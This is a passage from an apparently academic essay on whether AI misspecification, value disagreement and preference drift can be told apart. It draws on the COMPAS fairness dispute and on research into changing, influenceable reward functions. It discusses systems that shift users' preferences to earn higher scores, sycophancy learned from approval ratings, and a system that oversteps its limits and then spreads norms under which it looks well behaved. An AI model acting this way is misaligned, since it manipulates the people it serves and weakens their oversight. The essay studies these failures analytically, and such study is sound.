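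Dobbe and colleagues' own position relies on Chang's idea of *parity*. Two options are on a par if they are comparable in importance, but neither is better and they are not equal. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), an earlier version of the paper, explains Chang's view that a person facing such options can create a reason for one by committing to it. On this account, the hospital's target would come into existence when somebody adopted it, as Turner says a specification does. Chang was writing about one person with one will, though, and a group that cannot agree has no single will to commit. Dobbe and colleagues extend the idea to groups and acknowledge that this makes the choice political.

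### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS is a commercial program that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. Broward County in Florida used it mainly to decide whom to release before trial. The news organisation ProPublica obtained the county's scores from 2013 and 2014 and looked up which defendants were arrested again within two years. ProPublica's *Machine Bias* reported that the program was wrong about black and white defendants at roughly the same rate, but made different kinds of mistakes about each group. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives the counts, treating every score above 4 as higher risk.

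| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Not rearrested, low risk | 990 | 1,139 |
| Not rearrested, higher risk | 805 | 349 |
| Rearrested, low risk | 532 | 461 |
| Rearrested, higher risk | 1,369 | 505 |
| False positives, as a share of those not rearrested | 45% | 23% |
| False negatives, as a share of those rearrested | 28% | 48% |
| Share of higher-risk defendants rearrested | 63% | 59% |

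Among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have had a higher-risk score. ProPublica concluded that the program was biased.

Northpointe, the developer, looked mainly at the last row. equivant's *Response to ProPublica*, which sets out the company's case, "unequivocally rejects" the finding of racial bias and appeals to *predictive parity*, the standard that a higher-risk label should be equally likely to be correct for either group. Other critics of ProPublica appealed to *calibration*, the standard that a given score should mean the same chance of reoffending regardless of race. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, confirmed that COMPAS roughly met both standards and failed ProPublica's, which she calls *error rate balance*.

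She also proved that this was no coincidence. Let p be the share of a group that reoffends (its base rate), PPV the share of its higher-risk members who reoffend, and FPR and FNR its rates of false positives and false negatives. Then

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

If two groups have the same PPV but different base rates, they cannot also have the same FPR and the same FNR. In the Broward data the base rates were 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants.

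Suppose there are two groups of 100 people, and 50 people in the first group and 40 in the second will reoffend. A program flags 60% of the reoffenders in each group, and 60% of the people it flags in each group do reoffend. In the first group it flags 50 people, 30 of them correctly, so it wrongly flags 20 of the 50 people who would not have reoffended, a rate of 40%. In the second it flags 40 people, 24 of them correctly, so it wrongly flags 16 of 60, a rate of 27%. The program is fair by Northpointe's standard because its flags are equally accurate in both groups, but unfair by ProPublica's because it wrongly flags a larger share of non-reoffenders in the first. If an engineer cut the mistaken flags in the first group from 20 to 13 and kept the 30 correct ones, the error rates would be nearly equal, at 26% and 27%, but a flag would be right 70% of the time in the first group and 60% in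 the second. This would resolve ProPublica's complaint, but the program would no longer be fair by Northpointe's standard.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, reached a similar result for scores instead of yes-or-no labels. They show that scores can be calibrated within each group and also have equal averages across groups, both for reoffenders and for non-reoffenders, only if the program predicts perfectly or the groups have the same base rate. Approximate versions of these conditions can hold together only if the data come close to one of those two cases. The result applies to human judges too. Kleinberg and colleagues expressly decline to recommend one standard over another.

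On the central point, "biased" named a dispute about COMPAS rather than a bug. Correcting the swapped weights at the hospital would have required no sacrifice from the doctor. COMPAS had no such repair, because with imperfect predictions and different base rates, a change that fully satisfied ProPublica would have broken the standard Northpointe defended. Each could call the other's repair a new fault. Hamilton (2019), a lawyer and criminologist, identifies choosing which classification error to count as one of the discursive strategies in the conflict. Chouldechova says that fairness is a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one.

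Some of the dispute was about ordinary mistakes, though. According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), ProPublica assembled its dataset incorrectly and reported an overall reoffending rate of 45.1% instead of 36.2%. Anyone can accept that correction, whatever they think about fairness. It also changes the share of higher-risk defendants who reoffended, which Northpointe relied on, but hardly affects the error rates ProPublica relied on. Other critics said that ProPublica's cut-off of 4 was too low and that 7 would be better, but Chouldechova found that the imbalance in error rates persisted at 7.

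Neither ProPublica nor Northpointe was obviously the principal. The county used the scores, and its courts acted for the public. If the county had decided in advance that a score must mean the same thing for everyone, ProPublica could still have called the program unjust but would have been wrong to call it misspecified. The theorems show that no objective can satisfy both standards, but not whose standard the county should have adopted, or whether it had one at all.

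### Who chooses the principal?

The obvious remedy at the hospital is to name a principal, but whoever does so needs the standing to choose, and others can contest that standing too. The doctor proposes the medical committee, where doctors have a majority, and the administrator proposes the board, which he advises. Both proposals are reasonable, but each favours the person making it. The regional health authority could choose between them, but patients may then ask why the authority should decide when they are the ones waiting.

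Großmann uses this regress against the suggestion that AI systems should follow principles chosen by a fair process. In his view, this only replaces the problem of finding the right values with the problem of defining a fair process. The same difficulty arises in Kierans and colleagues' model over the choice of population, and in Dobbe and colleagues' framework over who counts as a stakeholder.

Even if further objections are always possible, how much the regress matters depends on whether people actually stop objecting at some point, which varies from case to case. Kierans and colleagues ask where an AI system's allegiance should lie when a child wants Alexa to play "Baby Shark" and a parent wants anything else. The child contests the parent's authority, but most people would still say that the parent decides, and they would not feel obliged to justify parental authority from first principles.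 Facebook's users, shareholders and governments have no such accepted arrangement among them, so the regress is a serious problem there.

### When disagreement proves nothing

The argument is weakest at premise 3, that nothing makes one claim better than the other. People often disagree about whether something is an error even when the question has an answer. Suppose the hospital's rules give the head doctor the final say over the waiting list and the administrator has never read them. The two may disagree, but the head doctor is the only principal, and the formula with the administrator's weights is misspecified. A critic therefore can't infer premise 3 merely from the fact that people disagree.

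The inference also undermines itself. The doctor presumably thinks her claim is better than the administrator's, so she disputes premise 3. If a dispute were enough to remove the fact, it would also remove the fact that the claims are equal, and the strong conclusion would lose the premise it depends on. Its defenders need a separate reason to think the claims are equal, such as two contracts that give the same power to different people.

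An epistemicist might go further and suggest that one of the two standards in the COMPAS case is morally correct, though some people have failed to see it. That would not settle whether the program was misspecified. If justice requires equal error rates but the county wanted scores that mean the same for everyone, the objective is unjust but correctly specified. For "misspecified" to apply in a contested case, there must be a fact about who the principal is and what it wants. Contracts, job descriptions and statutes often establish that fact, whichever standard is morally correct.

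Dobbe and colleagues' distinction between uncertainty and indeterminacy suggests asking, as a rough test, whether more information would lead the parties to agree. ProPublica and Northpointe worked from the same data, and the theorems showed how both could be right about their own figures without giving either a reason to switch standards. This points towards indeterminacy, although people can also be stubborn about facts.

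In *How AI Systems Think About Education*, Autenrieth (2026) asked 23 experts to rate 48 principles for AI in teaching. They agreed on 29 but not on the other 19. When they reconsidered some of the principles with concrete examples, they agreed on two more, so part of the disagreement may have come from the wording. They remained divided over emotional support. Of the 17 experts who answered the last round, eight wanted an AI system to notice stress and refer the learner to a person, one wanted it to give support directly, and eight thought both important, depending on the context.

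Autenrieth then put scenarios based on the same principles to GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from November 2025. The model's preferences were consistent, and it departed from the experts where they disagreed with one another. He asks what such a model should be aligned to. The pattern is partly inevitable, since no model can match experts who contradict one another. He also set a demanding threshold, counting a principle as unsettled if fewer than 70% of the experts gave it one of the top two marks out of nine, so some of the 19 unsettled principles may reflect lukewarm support more than opposed targets. Even on his count, the experts shared a target for well over half of the principles, and a tutoring system that violated one of those would be misspecified by nearly every panelist's standard.

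A critic can reply that an engineer who has to choose the weights by Monday can't use an answer nobody can find. That is a fair practical point, but it supports a different conclusion, that we can't tell whether the formula is misspecified. The hospital should at least look up its rules before anyone decides that there is no answer.

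## The argument from changing preferences

Suppose the hospital does look up its rules, and they give the head doctor the final say over the waiting list. Everybody now agrees that she is the principal, but she may still not be a settled one, because her target can change. A year after the programmer swapped her weights, she has changed her mind and now ranks patient B above patient A, as the faulty formula does.

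She may have changed her mind because she thought about people who wait too long, or because she saw patients like B at the top of the list every morning until that seemed normal. In the second case, the program has changed the standard by which she judges it, and the gap between objective and target has narrowed even though nobody changed the formula.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) begins with a more everyday case. Alice has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food. Whatever the assistant does, it goes against one of her requests. In a second version, the assistant has learned in training that Alice ends up more satisfied if it soothes her worries than if it keeps encouraging healthy habits. So it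 soothes them, and she ends up eating badly and truly content, an outcome that might have horrified her when she first asked for help.

The argument against the standard view is that an objective is right or wrong depending on what a person wants at a particular time. If she wants conflicting things at two times, and neither time has authority over the other, there is no fact about whether the objective is misspecified unless someone specifies a time.

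### A model in which the judge can change

The usual model of an AI system's decisions is a *Markov decision process*. At each step the system observes the state of the world, takes an action and receives a reward, and the world moves to a new state. The reward function stays the same throughout. Carroll and colleagues replace it with a family of reward functions, one for each condition the person might be in. Their *dynamic-reward* model has these parts:

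- S is the set of possible states of the outside world, and s is one of them.
- Θ is the set of *cognitive states* the person could be in, and θ is one of them. A cognitive state includes anything that affects how the person rates what happens, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions.
- A is the set of actions open to the system, and a is one of them.
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that the world moves to s′ and the person to θ′, if the world is in s, the person is in θ and the system does a.
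- R_θ(s, a, s′) is the score that a person in state θ gives to a step in which the system does a and the world goes from s to s′.

The person's state appears in T, so the system's actions can change what the person wants. R_θ can also score steps at which the person is in a state other than θ. For example, a man can have views, both when sober and when drunk, on whether his friends should give him his car keys when he is drunk.

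A policy π is *optimal with respect to θ* if it earns the highest expected total when a person in state θ scores every step. That total is

EU_θ(π) = E_π [ Σₜ R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) ],

where the sum runs over all the steps t, and E_π is the average over everything that might happen if the system follows π. The number of steps is the *horizon*. A case is *normatively ambiguous* if no single policy is optimal with respect to every cognitive state the person could reach. An ordinary decision process has only one θ, so it can't be ambiguous.

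### Bob and the conspiracy theories

At each step in Carroll and colleagues' main example, the system either shows Bob conspiracy theories or does nothing. Showing them makes him a conspiracy theorist or keeps him one, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. Natural Bob gives −100 to every step at which the system shows him conspiracy theories, even when he would be a conspiracy theorist and enjoying them. Influenced Bob gives +100 to the same steps, even when he would have stopped believing. Natural Bob gives 10 to doing nothing, and influenced Bob gives it −100. If Bob starts in his natural state, the totals over three steps are as follows.

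| Who scores the steps | Never show | Always show |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob, all three | 30 | −300 |
| Influenced Bob, all three | −300 | 300 |
| Bob as he is at each step | 30 | 100 |

Natural Bob's best policy is never to show the material and influenced Bob's is always to show it, so the case is normatively ambiguous.

The last row gives the *real-time* score, which counts each step by Bob's preferences at that step. This score can reward the system for influencing Bob, even though it seems to respect him by using the preferences he has at the time. Influencing him scores −100 at the first step, when natural Bob objects, and 100 at every step after that, when influenced Bob's preferences apply. Over two steps the total is 0, against 20 for leaving him alone. Over three or more, influencing him scores higher, and the advantage grows with the horizon.

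Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version for cases with two cognitive states, no chance events and a change the person can't reverse. If the long-run average score after the change exceeds the best average available without it by some margin, a system that plans far enough ahead will cause the change. They argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning come close to real-time scoring, because their reward is usually engagement, such as clicks, which reflect what the user wants at that moment.

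The real-time score is hard to defend on the grounds that Bob would have given a number far below −100 if he really dreaded becoming a conspiracy theorist. Over ten steps, the number would have to be below −800 to keep the system from influencing him. But influenced Bob could then raise his own numbers in reply, and neither has a reason to stop first. Adding the scores also assumes that a point means the same to both of them, and nothing in the example justifies that.

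### Keeping the first preferences

Another option is to score every step by Bob's initial preferences. If he starts out natural, the system leaves him alone, which seems right. If he starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the system keeps showing him conspiracy material forever. Even if he comes out of it by chance and now hates the material, the system will still try to draw him back in, because only his initial preferences count. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. Retraining the system on fresh preferences may not fix the problem, since if the system has kept Bob a conspiracy theorist, he will ask for more of the same. They see a similar danger in a therapy chatbot that learns what its user wants at the start. If the user initially endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot may encourage them, even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

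An assistant that follows a person's initial preferences can still change that person. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from *Reasons and Persons* (1984), by the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man named Derek has one great ambition, to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He is doing nothing about it, but his AI assistant could motivate him. If he becomes a poet, he will dislike the life, and in their version he rates it −10 at every step. The assistant should push him into poetry and keep him there if it goes by his initial preferences, but should leave him alone if it goes by his preferences at each step.

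Carroll and colleagues mark the push into poetry as undesirable, which is less obvious than their verdict on Bob. Derek never expected poetry to make him happy, so his later misery does not show that his ambition was a mistake, and plenty of people admire those who stick to a hard calling. The case still refutes the idea that a system judged only by a person's initial preferences has no incentive to change them.

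### Eight notions of alignment

Real-time and initial scoring are two of eight *notions of alignment* that Carroll and colleagues compare. Each is a way to decide whose scores count at which steps.

| Notion | Whose scores count | Main fault |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each step | It pays to move the person into a state that gives higher scores |
| Final reward | The person's at the end, for all steps | Earlier objections count for nothing, so almost any influence pays if the person comes round to it |
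| Initial reward | The person's at the start, for all steps | Lock-in, or misery for the sake of an old wish |
| Natural shifts reward | Those of the states the person would have passed through without the system | No credit for helping the person to change for the better, and unwanted influence remains possible |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each step, but the system must leave the course of their preferences as it would have been | Often leaves little to do except nothing |
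| Myopic reward | The person's now, for the next step only | Ignores later costs, and so may favour clickbait |
| Privileged reward | Those of one chosen state, for all steps | Somebody has to choose the state, and the system may still move the person away from it |
| ParetoUD | Those of every reachable state, each with a veto over anything worse than inaction | Often only inaction passes |

Final reward resembles the common way of training chatbots, in which people rate a reply after reading it. Carroll and colleagues suggest this may help explain sycophancy, because a reply that flatters the reader into approving of it counts as a success.

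Their own proposal is ParetoUD, where UD stands for "unambiguous desirability". A policy is unambiguously desirable if every reachable state of the person rates it at least as highly as the system's doing nothing. From these policies, the system picks one for which any alternative that one state rates higher is rated lower by another. Taylor, for example, can't decide between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. The cook Taylor might become would rather have been pushed towards cooking, and the teacher towards teaching, but all of Taylor's possible selves agree that staying stuck is worst. So the system is allowed to push Taylor either way. Natural Bob vetoes every policy that shows him conspiracy theories, so in his case the system may do nothing.

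Carroll and colleagues work out what each of the eight notions recommends in five invented cases. In their judgement, six can recommend something plainly undesirable. The exceptions are constrained real-time reward, which recommends inaction in all five cases, and ParetoUD, which recommends it in four. Recommending inaction so often is a serious drawback, because many people would want a tutor or a therapy chatbot in order to change. Inaction is also hard to define for a system that has to show its user something. In the clickbait case, Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as inaction, and admit that the choice is somewhat arbitrary.

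### The same numbers with another story

The failure of eight notions doesn't prove that a ninth would fail too. Carroll and colleagues have a more general argument, which relies on a retelling of Bob's story with different characters. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can either nudge her to exercise or do nothing. While she is tired, she doesn't want to be nudged. If the trainer nudges her, she becomes energised and is glad it did. She now wants it to nudge her whenever she is tired, although she knows she won't want the nudges then.

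The actions, scores and transitions in Diana's case are the same as in Bob's. Many people who object to what happens to Bob will approve of what happens to Diana, or at least be less sure that it is wrong. Suppose the system ought to heed natural Bob and energised Diana. Then no rule based only on the mathematical structure can be right in both cases, because it has to treat them alike.

An obvious objection is that the mathematics may leave out what matters, perhaps that the system deceives Bob but only encourages Diana, or that Diana hired the trainer to get her off the couch. Carroll and colleagues concede that their argument depends partly on an incomplete description, but doubt that developers could ever include everything relevant in the scores. They also acknowledge that a person in their model can't directly score a change from one cognitive state to another, so Bob can object to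 being turned into that person only by objecting to the individual steps.

This limits what the argument establishes about misspecification. It shows that we cannot tell from a list of scores which self has the authority to judge, but a contract with the trainer might settle that. If Diana signed up to be nudged when she was tired, a trainer that leaves her on the couch has a faulty objective by the target she gave it, even though we could not have learned this from the scores alone.

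### Is there one target underneath?

A defender of the standard view can suggest that Bob has a single true reward function and that both sets of scores are distorted readings of it. Carroll and colleagues doubt that people have a true reward function. Even if one exists, they see only two ways to learn it. A learning method could correct for all the biases and inconsistencies in what people say and do, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that behaviour alone can't separate what people want from how irrationally they pursue it. Or the person could give feedback that already matches the true reward function, but only an ideally informed and unbiased person could do that. Carroll and colleagues note that the philosopher Roderick Firth described such an observer as omniscient.

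Another suggestion is to treat Bob's cognitive state as one more fact about the world and give the system a single reward function that takes it into account. Carroll and colleagues answer that this either amounts to real-time scoring, and so has the same faults, or leaves open which of Bob's selves should score which step. But they prove that once somebody has chosen how to score whole histories, an ordinary decision process with a fixed reward function can represent that choice, provided its states record everything that has happened so far. The ambiguity therefore lies entirely in choosing how to score histories. Once that choice is made, a developer has a definite standard and can fall short of it through ordinary specification error.

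Carroll and colleagues define a person's reward function as whatever the best available learning method would produce if applied to that person in that state. This definition has a weakness, because such a method may record a change when someone has just eaten breakfast and doesn't want another, has learned a new fact, or is in a bad mood. They agree that these shouldn't generally count as changes in what a person wants, but leave the matter to the learning method. Some cases that are ambiguous in the model may therefore involve no change of target. If Alice asks for fast food because she wrongly believes that her illness has gone, her target may still be good health.

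Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, offer another way to read Alice's case. They hold that preferences come in layers, from immediate wants through practical goals to identity and values, and that these layers can conflict at once. On that account, Alice may have wanted both the burger and her health all along, and wanted the burger more that evening. She would not have switched targets, but it would also be hard to say that she had one definite target in the first place.

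### Systems that move their own target

Großmann uses the term *performative target shift*, adapted from "performative prediction", for the general problem that an AI system's actions may change the preferences and values by which people later evaluate it. In his example, widespread contact with AI systems may gradually make a whole society more willing to let them act on their own. A system that overstepped its limits by today's norms could then look well behaved by the norms it had helped to spread.

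Großmann's rule against hindsight requires people to fix the target before they see the outcome. It follows negligence law, which judges an act by what was knowable at the time. If an AI system had invented the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000, it would be odd to call the system misaligned because the invention did harm decades later. The rule is sensible for judging a single act, but for a system that runs for years, a target fixed at the start is the same as initial reward and brings the risk of lock-in.

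The hospital could instead judge each year's lists by the doctor's weights that year. It could use this rule to find which of last year's lists were wrong, and the rule could be a fair way to assign blame for them. But it would be a bad objective for the system, because a system that tries to do well by each year's standard gains from making next year's standard easier to meet.

Kanwal and Tran think such shifts are a normal part of how people come to want things. They cite research in which people value an option more after choosing it, especially when their preferences were initially weak. They also cite experiments in which people favour a medical treatment when they hear its survival rate rather than its death rate, although the odds are the same. Even asking people what they want can shape the answer. Kanwal and Tran therefore propose to govern how preferences develop, so that they stay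 coherent, well informed, safe from manipulation and acceptable to the person on reflection.

These criteria help in some cases. If the theories Bob believes are false, that is a reason to discount influenced Bob, whichever Bob came first. Derek's case is harder, because the man who longs to be a poet and the poet who hates it may both be well informed. Each may also endorse his own view on reflection, and then somebody has to decide whose reflection counts.

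### How far the argument reaches

A change in preferences does not by itself make a case ambiguous. If the doctor had moved only from 0.8 to 0.75, she would still have preferred A to B, and the swapped formula would have been wrong about that pair under either target. Carroll and colleagues give an example in which a person's scores change a great deal but the best policy stays the same. In the original state, the person gives 5 to the system doing nothing and 0 to it interfering. In the changed state, the scores are 25 and 20. Both the original and the changed self want to be left alone. Over three steps, real-time scoring gives the system 15 if it does nothing, but 45 if it interferes twice and then stops, because the changed self gives higher scores to everything. A developer who chose real-time scoring here would have made a specification error by either self's target.

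In the model, no policy is best for every self when a case is ambiguous, but some policies are still worse than others. For example, leaving Taylor stuck is wrong by all of Taylor's targets.

The definition is also very broad, because it counts every cognitive state that has some chance of occurring under some policy, however unlikely the state is and however the person would reach it. If the boat-racing agent could have persuaded OpenAI's researchers that circling a lagoon was the point of the game, their persuaded state would be reachable and the boat race would be normatively ambiguous. Few people would conclude from this that the game's score might have been the right objective. The definition makes more cases ambiguous as systems become more persuasive.

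A critic who argues from ambiguity to the conclusion that nothing is misspecified must also assume that the conflicting selves have equal authority. The argument from disagreement needed the same assumption about the doctor and the administrator, and it is no easier to establish here. It is doubtful in Bob's case, because a system should not gain approval by changing someone into a person who approves. It is more plausible in Derek's case, since both selves are recognisably him and neither has been deceived.

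Alice's case falls between the two. She foresaw that she would ask for fast food and told the assistant to refuse, so her first instruction was partly about whether to obey her earlier or later self. But people have the right to change their minds, and she never said whether she could withdraw the instruction.

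## The reply that error is relative but still definite

A defender of the three categories can accept that error is relative and still deny that the categories merge. The defender can argue that they only seem to merge because people don't specify whose target they mean, and at what time.

Clock readings need similar qualifiers. A clock that shows three o'clock is right or wrong only relative to a time zone and a date. If a woman in London misses a video call with a colleague in New York, her clock may have been slow, she may have read a New York time as a London time, or the clocks may have changed the night before. These are different kinds of explanation, even though the time on her clock is only right or wrong given those qualifiers.

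### Three comparisons

Let T(P, t) be the target of principal P at time t, and O the objective the system has. Let Q be another principal and t′ a later time. Then there is

- a specification error if O ≠ T(P, t),
- a value disagreement if T(P, t) ≠ T(Q, t), and
- a preference drift if T(P, t) ≠ T(P, t′).

Each line compares T(P, t) with a different thing, and those three things can vary independently. So we can't infer from a gap in one comparison whether there is a gap in the other two. In the table, the doctor's present target for the waiting list always gives urgency a weight of 0.8. The first three columns show the weight that each of the three things gives it.

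| Formula | Administrator today | Doctor in a year | Specification error for the doctor today? | Value disagreement? | Preference drift? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | No | No | No |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | Yes | No | No |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 | No | Yes | No |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 | No | No | Yes |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 | No | Yes | Yes |
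| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The last row describes the original hospital. If patient A's relative asks which of the three things happened there, the answer is that all three did.

Because each target here comes down to one number, we can also split up a complaint. The administrator's gap from the formula is

O − T(Q, t) = [O − T(P, t)] + [T(P, t) − T(Q, t)],

or −0.2 = −0.6 + 0.4. The typing mistake and his disagreement with the doctor pull in opposite directions and partly cancel. If the programmer corrects the mistake, the formula moves from 0.2 below the administrator's weight to 0.4 above it. He may well call the correction a fault, and by his own target he'd be right, but the doctor's complaint was still about a typing mistake.

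The comparisons are independent only if we measure specification error against one principal at one time. When the doctor and the administrator want different weights, every formula is misspecified for at least one of them. Likewise, if the doctor's target drifts and nobody updates the formula, it must be wrong for her at some point. Both results follow from the fact that one number can't equal two different numbers. They don't prove that the categories merge, as a critic might think, because we still need to know which target the formula missed.

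### Three axes of misalignment

The philosopher Travis LaCroix draws a similar distinction in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026). He starts from the principal-agent problem in economics, which arises when one person delegates a task to another whose aims or information may differ. He describes three axes along which things can go wrong with AI systems. The *objectives* axis is how well the system's objective captures what the principal wants. The *information* axis is how far the principal can observe, understand and check the system. The *principals* axis is the number and variety of people with a stake in the system.

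Predictive policing involves all three. On a charitable view, a police force wants to reduce crime, so it uses a program that predicts where crime will happen. The program learns from past arrests, which depend heavily on where officers were patrolling. More patrols lead to more arrests, which lead to more patrols. This is a specification error by the force's own target. The residents most affected have the least ability to correct the program, which is a problem of information as well as of whose interests count. Residents who want fewer patrols might object even if the program's predictions were perfect.

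LaCroix says the axes are separable in analysis but not independent in practice. Progress on one may cause problems on another, as when consulting more people makes the objective harder to define. This does not undermine the reply. High blood pressure and kidney disease can each cause the other, but doctors still treat them as two conditions.

His axes don't correspond exactly to the three comparisons. Time has no axis of its own, though he warns that any solution that assumes a fixed objective will eventually fail. The information axis has no counterpart in the notation. A system may be given exactly the objective its principal wants and still behave badly, because it learned something else in training and nobody could tell. The three comparisons therefore don't cover every way an AI system can fail.

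LaCroix also accepts that every instance of misalignment is relative to a particular principal or set of principals, so a model may be aligned for one and misaligned for another. He goes further and calls alignment *simpliciter*, meaning complete alignment on all axes and for all relevant principals, "incoherent for sufficiently complex systems". AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, comes closer to complete alignment because its goal is narrow and easy to formalise, and few people have a direct stake in it. "Incoherent" seems too strong where the obstacle is disagreement, because we understand what it would mean to satisfy both the doctor and the administrator, even though no formula can do it. "Impossible" would be enough, and it would still allow a definite answer about whether the model is aligned for each of them.

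A definite error may still be hard to measure. LaCroix argues that for complex objectives it is impossible in principle to measure the degree of misalignment, because anyone with a reliable measure of it could use that measure to design a better proxy. This conclusion is probably too strong, since the doctor may recognise a bad list without being able to write a formula that scores every possible list.

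### Who "we" are

Economist Anton Korinek and his co-author Avital Balwit make the choice of principal explicit in *Aligned with Whom?* (2022). They call an AI system *directly aligned* if it pursues goals consistent with those of its operator, regardless of its effects on anyone else, and *socially aligned* if it pursues goals consistent with those of society, taking into account everyone it affects.

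Korinek and Balwit give two versions of a story about Mark, who builds a recommendation system to maximise engagement on a social network. In both versions, the system increases political polarisation. In one, Mark finds out and carries on, which they call a failure of social alignment. In the other, he is dismayed, and they treat it as a failure of direct alignment because he gave the system too narrow a goal. The versions differ only in what Mark wants, so an investigator who examined the code and the social network but knew nothing about Mark could not tell a specification error from a value disagreement between Mark and the public. This supports the reply, since the diagnosis depends on the facts about Mark and is definite once we know them.

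Korinek and Balwit complain that common definitions of alignment don't specify whom an AI system should be aligned with. Stuart Russell, for example, worries about objectives that are imperfectly aligned with "our own", and it is unclear whether "our" refers to the operators, some larger group or all of humanity. *Alignment as Aimability or as Goalcraft?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, tries to clarify the terminology by separating *aimability*, making AI systems do what somebody intends, from *goalcraft*, choosing good goals for them. But its definition of aimability refers to what "the creator/developer/owner/user" intends, and these could be different people with different intentions.

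Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021) point out in *The Challenge of Value Alignment* that most technical discussion imagines one person and one agent. With only one person, there is no need to say whose target you mean, so it is easy to see why people leave this out. In a comment on *Misgeneralization as a misnomer*, a post about AI systems that learn the wrong goal, Steven Byrnes describes a programmer who expects her software to do one thing, sees it do another and tells a friend that it "did the wrong thing". Her friend understands that she means wrong by the specification or by the idea in her head. Another commenter still dislikes the word "misgeneralization" because it suggests that there is some natural, correct way to generalise. On the view that error is relative but definite, there need not be one, because the programmer's idea is enough to define an error.

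Paul Christiano names the principal in his definition of alignment. In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), he says that an AI system A is aligned with an operator H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do." This makes alignment a matter of motive. An assistant that buys apples because it thinks H likes them is aligned by this definition even if H prefers oranges, because it is trying to do what H wants and is only mistaken about what that is. Christiano separates the problem of getting an AI system to try to do the right thing from the problem of working out what that is.

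The definition still needs to specify a time. Christiano says an aligned assistant may be wrong about what H wants "at a particular moment in time", but he does not say which moment counts if H changes. When Alice orders fast food, an assistant trying to do what she wants has to know whether that means her target now or her target when she first asked for help.

### Aiming before choosing

In *What I mean by "alignment is in large part about making cognition aimable at all"* (2023), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) says he believes that most of the alignment problem would remain even if everyone agreed on a target, because the hard part is pointing a powerful mind at any target at all. He expects the first such minds to be a tangle of parts with no clean goal, whose eventual behaviour depends on how the conflicts among those parts resolve. His example is the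 "diamond maximizer", an AI system that would single-mindedly produce diamonds. Training that might make a system care a little about diamonds in some situations would not achieve this.

The diamond example is useful to the reply because nobody has a moral stake in diamonds. If engineers can't make a system pursue even the diamond goal, their failure can't be a disagreement about values. However, the failure would arise in building the system rather than in stating the goal, which engineers might do perfectly. The example therefore separates technical failure from disagreement but reveals little about specification error. Soares also says that his post clarifies his view rather than arguing for it.

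In *Aligned to whom?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call the question of whose values to use "moot" at present, because humanity can't put any particular goal into an AI system. They defer the question without denying that it matters. Their claim is about superintelligence and does not apply to simpler systems. The hospital's programmer can enter either the doctor's weights or the administrator's with perfect accuracy, and the choice matters a great deal to patient A.

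Others doubt that the work can be done in this order. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, holds that the technical and normative parts of the problem are interrelated. In Kenton and colleagues' summary, his reasons are that different targets require different data, some of it more expensive or less reliable, and that some moral theories suit existing machine learning methods better than others. Cederborg and Chi, in *The case for more Alignment Target Analysis (ATA)*, add that it may be hard to build sufficiently helpful AI assistants without accidentally locking in a target.

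These are good reasons for engineers and philosophers to talk early, but they concern how people come to adopt a target. The comparisons apply to whatever target they adopt. Suppose the hospital gives waiting time a large weight because days are easier to count than urgency. If it has come to want that weighting, ease of measurement has shaped its target. If it still cares mainly about urgency and counts days for convenience, it has a poor proxy. These are different situations, though it may be hard to tell which one the hospital is in.

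### Which principal matters?

The notation does not specify P. Patient A's relative could receive a correct verdict for the doctor, the administrator and every patient on the list, and still not know whether the hospital owes her an apology. A defender can answer that this is a separate question about authority, and that the reply was only meant to distinguish the diagnoses.

This answer is correct, but if P can be anyone, almost every objective is misspecified for somebody. Most locks, for instance, are misspecified for a burglar. When people call a system misspecified, they usually mean that it fails somebody with a right to set the standard, which is why Turner speaks of jurisdiction. The reply shows what follows if the doctor has that right, but not whether she has it, and anyone who tries to decide that faces the regress about who gets to choose.

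LaCroix leaves this question to governance, as do Korinek and Balwit. LaCroix would ask whether a system is aligned *enough*, for whom and at what cost, rather than whether it is aligned. Somebody must choose among the principals to answer these questions, but asking them also presupposes that we can tell how well a system does by each principal's standard.

### Groups without a single target

A company or a public may have no target for the comparison. For example, three members of the hospital's board might consider three principles for ordering the list: urgency, waiting time and expected benefit from treatment.

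| Board member | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Urgency | Waiting time | Benefit |
| Two | Waiting time | Benefit | Urgency |
| Three | Benefit | Urgency | Waiting time |

Two of the three prefer urgency to waiting time, two prefer waiting time to benefit, and two prefer benefit to urgency. Whichever principle the board adopts, a majority would rather have another. Condorcet described such cycles in 1785. In 1950 Kenneth Arrow showed that, under a few mild conditions, no method of combining people's rankings is guaranteed to produce a consistent ranking unless one person's ranking always prevails.

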